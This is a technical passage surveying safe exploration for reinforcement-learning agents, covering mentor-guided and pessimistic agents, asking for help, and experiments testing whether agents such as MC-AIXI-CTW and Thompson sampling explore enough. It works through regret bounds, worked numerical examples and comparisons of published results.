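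Another approach is to rule out every action that might be disastrous and choose optimistically among the rest. In heaven and hell without the option to wait, this rules out both actions. In the class of all computable environments, every untried action leads to ruin in some environment that the evidence still allows, so the agent needs prior knowledge that some actions are safe. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, some existing guarantees of this type assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. Others assume that it knows a fully safe policy and gets periodic resets.

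The builder has to limit the total risk across all tests, not just the risk of each one, because small risks accumulate. A hundred independent tests with a 1% risk of ruin each have about a 63% chance of causing ruin. Under a limit on total risk, the agent has to give up any good action that it cannot show to be safe without trying it.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also get its information from a mentor who already knows how to stay safe. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. As with Inq, the probability of exploring depends on the expected information gain, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, and the agent also learns to predict the mentor.

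If the horizon is bounded, the probability that Mentee defers to its mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps.

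Only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and choose a fatal action that looks profitable. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this by reversing the optimistic rule. Their agent adds environments to a set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ in order of posterior weight until the set holds more than a share $\beta$ of the total weight. It then follows

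$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

In the example with the single test, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ leaves out the fatal case, since the other two cases have 99% of the weight. It still refuses the test, because trying the action is worth only $0.5\,\gamma$ in the case where it gives nothing. A pessimist has little reason to explore on its own, so this agent needs a mentor too.

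To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior and computes the mentor's value in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

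Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can detect within given limits of time and memory. Consider an environment $\mu_E$ that copies the true one until $E$ happens and then gives no reward for ever. Before $E$ happens, both environments predict every percept equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at some constant $c_E$. As long as $\mu_E$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

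$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The main attraction of the method is that the builder doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. With $c_E = 0.001$ and a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the weight on the truth rises before the agent takes over. Even at a weight of 0.5, $\beta$ would still have to be 0.999995.

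The theorem applies to harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, and only to their first occurrence. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The agent is also intractable except for very simple classes of environments, and its performance guarantee has no rate of convergence. But Cohen and Hutter show that the agent does more than copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

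### Making the agent afraid to lose what it has

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from an ordinary Bayesian planner by changing the rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new situation and much to lose. Suppose the fatal case in the example gives −100 per step instead of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of the test falls from 0.541 to −0.459, so the agent stays with the option worth 0.5.

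A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's estimate of the best achievable value falls to −1 or below. A mentor also takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

These random periods alone require a lot of help from the mentor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, after a million steps, each period lasts about 230 steps and the agent acts for only about 100 steps between periods, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, this falls to about 26%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mentor is in control 19% of the time after a million steps and 3% after a billion.

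Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret against the best mentor grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, whereas the result for the earlier pessimist was purely asymptotic. They also prove that the agent's own optimising never makes any simple, computable condition on the history true for the first time. So if the mentors never cause a particular disaster that is simple to describe, the agent won't either.

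The factor multiplying $T^{2/3}$ grows with $L^2$, so stronger pessimism weakens the performance guarantee. With $L = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$, a single mentor and a prior weight of 1/100 on the truth, the bound is no better than the trivial one until the agent has taken about $10^{16}$ steps.

### Delegating risky choices

Kosoy's agent can hand any single action to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that it takes an optimal action with more than some minimum probability. It may otherwise perform poorly. In a bandit, where no action is dangerous, even an adviser that chooses at random can be sane.

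The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It draws one hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list gives the adviser zero probability of taking that action, and if one does, it delegates to the adviser. In heaven and hell, the adviser would never go left under one hypothesis and never go right under the other, so the agent delegates its first action, and that one delegation is enough to solve the problem.

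With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is, with high probability, of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, but the regret bound falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations grows only tenfold. However, the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. For ten hypotheses, bringing the bound down to 0.1 requires $1-\gamma$ to be about $10^{-10}$, even ignoring the remaining constants. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and the builder must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

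This guarantee compares the agent with an optimal policy, whereas the mentor-based guarantees ensure only that the agent matches the mentor. The comparison is possible because the adviser sometimes demonstrates the optimal action.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian inference over whole environments is usually intractable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces it with a measure of similarity between situations. In the paper's model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all $T$ steps. The agent never sees the payoffs and can only ask a mentor what to do in its current situation.

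They first prove that this can fail even with a perfectly safe mentor. If the agent asks the mentor on a share of steps that goes to zero, its probability of catastrophe goes to 1 in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With a million steps, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in almost every section. A wrong action has an average risk of less than one in 100,000, but the agent takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its probability of surviving is about 2%.

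The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and that advice carries over between similar situations. For example, if the mentor recommends an action for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, that action must be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help in these cases limits the damage from each. As $T$ grows, the agent's extra probability of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

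The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where the agent also has to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state, so an agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven loses reward at every later step. They split the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in the states the agent reaches. A departure from the mentor's path can reduce the agent's total reward by up to $T$, so the total risk of such departures has to go to zero, and a low average risk is not enough.

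Both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Without the constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if $n = 1$, but more than 500,000 if $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is barely an improvement on constant supervision when $n$ is large. They also assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

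*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent without a mentor. The agent has a baseline policy that works in familiar situations, and it may abstain from acting in any other. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent can achieve sublinear regret by acting cautiously in those that seem unfamiliar. If every situation is far from all familiar ones, the agent cannot safely learn where acting would be beneficial, and sublinear regret is impossible.

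## Testing an agent for insufficient exploration

An agent's exploration is easiest to judge in an environment where the tester can calculate the best possible reward. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses one such environment, a game of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent's only weakness is that it plays rock again after winning a round with rock. Otherwise it moves at random. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

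The agent must lose to rock before it can exploit the weakness. The best policy plays scissors until that happens and then plays paper once, which is certain to win. Losing to rock takes three rounds of scissors on average, and the expected total score over those rounds is zero because wins and losses cancel. The agent therefore gains, on average, one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per round.

An agent that always plays paper never loses to rock. The opponent therefore never has a winning rock to repeat, and the agent sees it move at random.

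| Measurement | Result for the agent that always plays paper |
|---|---|
| predicted minus achieved reward per round | 0 |
| best possible minus achieved reward per round | 0.25 |
| rounds in which it has played scissors | 0 |
| average gain over two rounds from one forced move of scissors | 1/3 |

The forecast error in the first row goes to zero for good and bad policies alike, so a small value doesn't show that the agent has explored enough. The second row shows the loss directly, but only because the game is simple enough to solve. Counting visits works in any simulator, but a count of zero can be harmless, as with rock in this game, which the best policy never plays.

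For the last row, the tester makes the agent play scissors once and then lets it go back to paper. In one case out of three, the opponent's rock beats the scissors, the opponent repeats rock, and paper wins the next round. The forced round gains nothing on average, so a tester who looked only at that round's reward would miss the effect. It takes about 160 trials with the forced move and 160 without to put the difference three standard errors above zero. The tester can also record the agent's estimate for scissors beforehand. Here the estimate is 0 points and the real average is 1/3, so the agent underrates scissors.

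Forcing a single move isn't always enough. An agent that always plays rock gains nothing from being forced to play scissors once, because its next rock only draws against the opponent's rock. The tester would have to force scissors and then paper, or let the agent learn from the forced rounds and check whether its policy changes. If an untried action might do permanent damage, the tester should force it only in a simulator.

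### Scores of a scaled-down AIXI

The rock-paper-scissors game was one of nine test problems for MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that approximates AIXI with a limited class of models and a short search. The others included small mazes, simplified poker and a version of PacMan in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Veness and colleagues compared the program on eight of the problems with two earlier agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever those agents could run. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both.

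In each test's learning phase, the program took a random action at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast exploration declines and is not a discount factor. It then ran for 5,000 steps without random actions, and its score was the average reward over those steps. The table shows how much learning the program needed to play near-optimally. The share of random actions is calculated from the published values of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$.

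| Problem | Learning steps | Random actions | Score | Score with a simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheese maze | 2,500 | 88% | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| tiger | 25,000 | 36% | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| extended tiger | 50,000 | 78% | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 33% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 79% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
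| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The program reached the best possible score in rock-paper-scissors, but it made 95% of its moves at random while learning. Even in Kuhn poker, about 78% of the first 5,000 steps were random actions. The scores therefore show that the program can learn a good model from varied data and plan well with it, but not whether its own planning would have collected such data.

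Veness and colleagues added the random actions to make up for the program's short search, which covered 2 to 12 steps depending on the problem. They also adapted Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies to the kind of environment the program can model, but the result requires the planning horizon to grow with the agent's lifespan. The experiments kept the horizon fixed, so they don't test this result.

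The amount of random exploration also varied between problems. At the chosen settings, the program would make about 90 random moves in its entire life in the one-dimensional maze and about a million in tic-tac-toe. Among the baselines, U-Tree acted at random on 5% to 20% of steps. Active-LZ did so on 95%, because it surprisingly scored slightly worse at 5%, 20% and 50%. A difference in score between two of these agents can therefore come from the data they collected as well as from how they learned.

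The last column shows that bad planning can look like insufficient exploration. In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and another a pot of gold, and the agent has to find out which is which. It can listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the right answer 85% of the time. In the extended version, it must stand up before it can open a door, but listening works only while it is seated. With the simpler planner, which simulates random behaviour after the first action, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97, close to the −1 an agent would get by always listening. The amount of learning and the number of simulated futures were the same, so a tester who saw only the lower score might have blamed insufficient exploration for a fault in the planning.

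PacMan had about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and nobody knew the best possible score. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Insufficient exploration could explain this, but so could searching only four steps ahead or using a model that keeps too little of the history.

### One maze, several ways to explore

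*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser program for comparing a Bayes-optimal agent with Thompson sampling and several knowledge-seeking agents. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a shorter account with some further results. The program also includes BayesExp, but neither account reports scores for it.

The standard test is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on every step the agent spends there. Any step without that reward gives a reward of −1. The agent can see only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. In most tests, it knows the layout of the maze and starts with a uniform prior over the dispenser's location. Each agent ran 50 times, typically for 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its planner usually looked six steps ahead and simulated 600 futures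 per decision.

One experiment gave the Bayes-optimal agent a dogmatic prior. The agent believed that the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps that would give it a reward of −5 per step forever, so it stayed in the corner, where its reward was −1 per step. It predicted the reward for waiting correctly throughout the run. The maze had no traps, and an agent that stands on the dispenser receives a reward of about 75 per step. Forcing the agent to take a single step out of the corner would have revealed its mistake.

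Another agent's failure does show up in the forecast error. This agent acts as if the first environment in a fixed list were the true one until an observation strictly contradicts it. That environment had the dispenser on the starting tile. A real dispenser sometimes dispenses nothing, so no number of empty steps could strictly contradict this, and the agent waited there for the whole run. It expected a reward of about 75 per step and got −1. If the dispenser had been there, the probability of 200 empty steps in a row would have been about $10^{-120}$.

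When Aslanides made the dispenser give a reward on every step, the same agent beat the Bayes-optimal one. One step without a reward was now enough to rule out a tile, and the list happened to start with tiles near the entrance, where the dispenser was. The Bayes-optimal agent went deeper into the maze before searching thoroughly near the entrance, because its prior was uniform.

### Coverage and reward

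Aslanides measured the percentage of reachable tiles that each knowledge-seeking agent had visited after 200 steps. The figures are given with one standard deviation.

| What the agent seeks | Agent knows the layout | Agent must learn the layout and payouts |
|---|---|---|
| information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| surprise, $-\log\xi$ | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |
| low probability, $-\xi$ | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |

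The agent that seeks information gain does best in both columns, but the first column partly measures what the agents do after they have stopped exploring. Once they find the dispenser, they know everything about the maze. The information seeker then wanders at random and happens to visit more tiles. The other two stay on the dispenser, because its irregular payouts are the only unpredictable thing left. In the second column, part of the difference between the last two agents probably comes from the planner, which needs an upper limit on the agent's utility. But $-\log\xi$ has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily.

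An agent can have high coverage and still behave poorly. The information seeker in the second column passed the dispenser early on and kept exploring, because its objective doesn't include reward. An agent that found the dispenser on its first walk and stayed there would visit few tiles and earn far more. Visiting a tile once may also be too little. The dispenser gives no reward on a quarter of all steps, so an agent needs four steps without reward on a tile before the chance of missing a dispenser there falls below 1%.

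The two agents that seek improbable observations also earned more reward on average than the Bayes-optimal agent, although they ignore reward. This puzzled Aslanides, who expected the Bayes-optimal agent's reward to be an upper bound for any agent with the same prior. Simulating more futures for the Bayes-optimal agent didn't change the result, and he could not rule out a bug.

The choice of test may also be responsible. A Bayes-optimal agent does best on average over all the places where the dispenser could be, but all 50 runs put the dispenser in the same place, and another agent may well do better there. A tester could check this by drawing a new location from the agent's prior for every run. Repeating the same maze averages out only the randomness in the payouts and the planner.

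The two accounts also differ on how well the Bayes-optimal agent performed when it had to learn the layout. Both report that it explored more of the maze. According to the thesis, it earned considerably less because it sometimes left the dispenser to look for others, whereas Aslanides and colleagues report that it performed significantly better because it was less likely to get stuck. They also show a run in a larger maze with several dispensers, in which the agent explored widely but settled for an inferior dispenser without finding the best one.

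### What the planner contributes

Thompson sampling did poorly in this maze, never finding the dispenser within the first 50 steps in 50 runs. After sampling an environment, the agent walks to the dispenser's tile in that environment and waits there until the next sample, although a few steps would be enough to test the tile. If the tile lies beyond the planning horizon, the agent does nothing useful. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because each empty tile makes the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser.

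This result doesn't contradict the theorem that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The agent in the theorem follows each sample for an effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon that leaves out 10% of the discount weight is 230 steps, which is longer than the whole experiment. The program instead followed each sample for its short planning horizon.

Computing time also affected the comparison. A Thompson sampling agent plans in one environment at a time, while the Bayes-optimal agent averages across a hundred. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the gap between them narrowed.

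Thompson sampling still beat a Q-learning agent that took random actions 5% of the time. The Q-learning agent's average reward was negative even after 200 steps, and Aslanides concludes that random exploration without a model is ineffective in this maze. But the agent identified its position only by the walls around it. A tile can have at most 16 arrangements of walls, so the agent mistook different tiles for one another. Its low score therefore doesn't show the effect of random exploration alone.

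To separate the effects of ignorance and poor planning, Aslanides also ran an agent that planned with the true environment. The difference between its reward and the Bayes-optimal agent's shows how much the Bayes-optimal agent lost by not knowing where the dispenser was. The informed agent still earned less than the best possible reward, and this shortfall shows how much was lost to poor planning. Aslanides explains that the planner wastes many simulations on plans such as going left, right, left and right again.

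His formula for the best possible average reward over $t$ steps is

$$\frac{D}{t}\,r_w + \theta\, r_c,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the dispenser, $r_w = -1$ the reward for a step of walking, $\theta = 0.75$ the payout probability and $r_c = 100$ the payout. As printed, the formula credits the agent with the full payout during the walk as well. For a dispenser 15 steps away and a run of 200 steps, it gives 74.9 instead of about 69.1. If the published curve follows this formula, the error accounts for part of the shortfall.

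Even an agent that knows its environment can fail to find the best plan. In a separate problem, a patient agent gets 1,000 every six steps and an impatient one gets 4 on every step. An agent that knew the environment earned the best possible average when a constant that governs the planner's search was between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.01 the agent was too short-sighted, and at the default value of 1 it found the large reward only some of the time. A tester who sees an agent take the small reward should repeat the test with the true environment and more search before concluding that the agent explored too little.

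A third substitution tests the data by training a copy of the agent, with the same model class and planner, on experience from a more exploratory policy. If the copy does much better, the original agent's behaviour has not given it the data it needs.

### Inq and AIQI

Cohen and colleagues also used grid worlds to compare Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal, with agents that have weaker guarantees. They point out that random actions, confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are enough for asymptotic optimality in MDPs. Inq is for environments that keep producing new situations, such as a conversation with a chatbot that never returns to the same state. A grid has a fixed number of tiles, so it can test how quickly an agent explores them, but not whether the agent keeps exploring in a world that never repeats. If the grid contains traps, exploring thoroughly lowers the score, as it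 did for Inq in the comparison with Mentee.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* compares AIQI-CTW, a computable version of the agent that predicts its own returns, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, using eight runs per experiment. AIQI-CTW performed better in all three for the same computing time. It decides much faster because it doesn't search through possible futures.

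MC-AIXI-CTW had far fewer resources in this comparison than it had needed for near-optimal play in the original tests.

| Problem | Needed for near-optimal play | Available in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 steps, 5,000 simulations per move | 10,000 steps, 200 simulations |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 steps, 250 simulations | 10,000 steps, 200 simulations |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 steps, 500 simulations | 10,000 steps, 40 simulations |

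AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps on each problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* states that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments therefore compare speed on a small budget and don't show which agent would eventually play better.

The two agents' exploration schedules also differed. In rock-paper-scissors, the listed settings make about 97% of MC-AIXI-CTW's moves random during its learning period of 5,000 steps. AIQI-CTW's exploration rate fell ten times as fast, to a permanent minimum of 1%. The published curves show reward during the run, so random moves lower them. The original tests of MC-AIXI-CTW avoided this by switching exploration off before measuring reward.

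AIQI-CTW's settings also lie outside the range that AIQI's theorem covers. In two of the games, the program distinguished only nine levels of return. With so few levels, the tolerance would have to exceed 1 whatever the discount factor, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The program did well in those games because they are short and simple enough that a coarse prediction of the return is sufficient.

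### Neural models and the cost of acting

A neural model of the environment can distinguish noise, which no amount of data removes, from uncertainty that more data would reduce. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, observe that most algorithms make this distinction when they fit the model but ignore it when they optimise the policy. These algorithms therefore plan greedily and explore too little. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause's algorithm, H-UCRL, uses the imaginary controls described in the section on optimism.

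An ordinary greedy planner can solve the problem with the added controls, so a tester can run a greedy and an optimistic agent with the same kind of network and the same planner, changing only the exploration rule. In experiments by Curi and colleagues, optimism sped up learning significantly when actions carried a penalty, a setting that is very difficult for existing model-based methods.

A corridor example shows why penalties matter. The agent starts at one end and can step left, step right or stand still. A place ten steps to the right gives a reward of 1 per step, but the agent has never been there, and its average model predicts no reward anywhere. If moving has no penalty, all plans look equally good to a greedy agent. If it breaks ties at random, it reaches the reward after 165 steps on average. If each move has a penalty of 0.01, standing still is the only plan with no predicted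 loss, so the greedy agent never moves.

An optimistic agent that still considers a reward at the far end possible is hardly affected. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values the walk at

$$0.99^{10}\cdot 1 - (1-0.99^{10})\cdot 0.01 \approx 0.90,$$

and it would set off even if each move cost 9. A Thompson sampling agent walks to the end whenever it samples a model with a reward there. If it gives such models a probability of 5%, that takes 20 samples on average.

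The greedy agent would also reach the end of the corridor if it took random actions on 10% of steps, after about 1,650 steps on average. This works only because the agent stays where each random move leaves it. If every wrong move sent it back to the start, as the wrong doors did in the 20-room example, it would almost never reach the end.

Greedy planning can also look adequate in the same corridor. If the reward rose a little with every step to the right, an agent whose model extrapolated this trend would walk to the end without any exploration rule. Tests with such informative rewards can't distinguish a greedy agent from an optimistic one. Aslanides's maze also doesn't contain the difficulty with penalties, because standing still there is penalised as much as walking.

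A tester can vary both factors, starting with no movement penalty and frequent rewards, then raising the penalty and making rewards rarer. Penalties also lower the best possible score, so the tester should compare each score with the best achievable at the same level. If the greedy agent falls behind only as the penalty rises, with the same model and planner, its lack of exploration is the likely cause. If an optimistic agent falls behind instead, the cause is harder to identify, because the imaginary controls enlarge the planning problem and its search can be too weak.

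Tuning can also hide insufficient exploration. If the builder chooses an exploration rate or bonus weight by trying several values on the test problem, the value that works already reflects how hard the reward is to find there. To learn how the agent will explore an unfamiliar environment, the tester has to choose these settings on other problems first.
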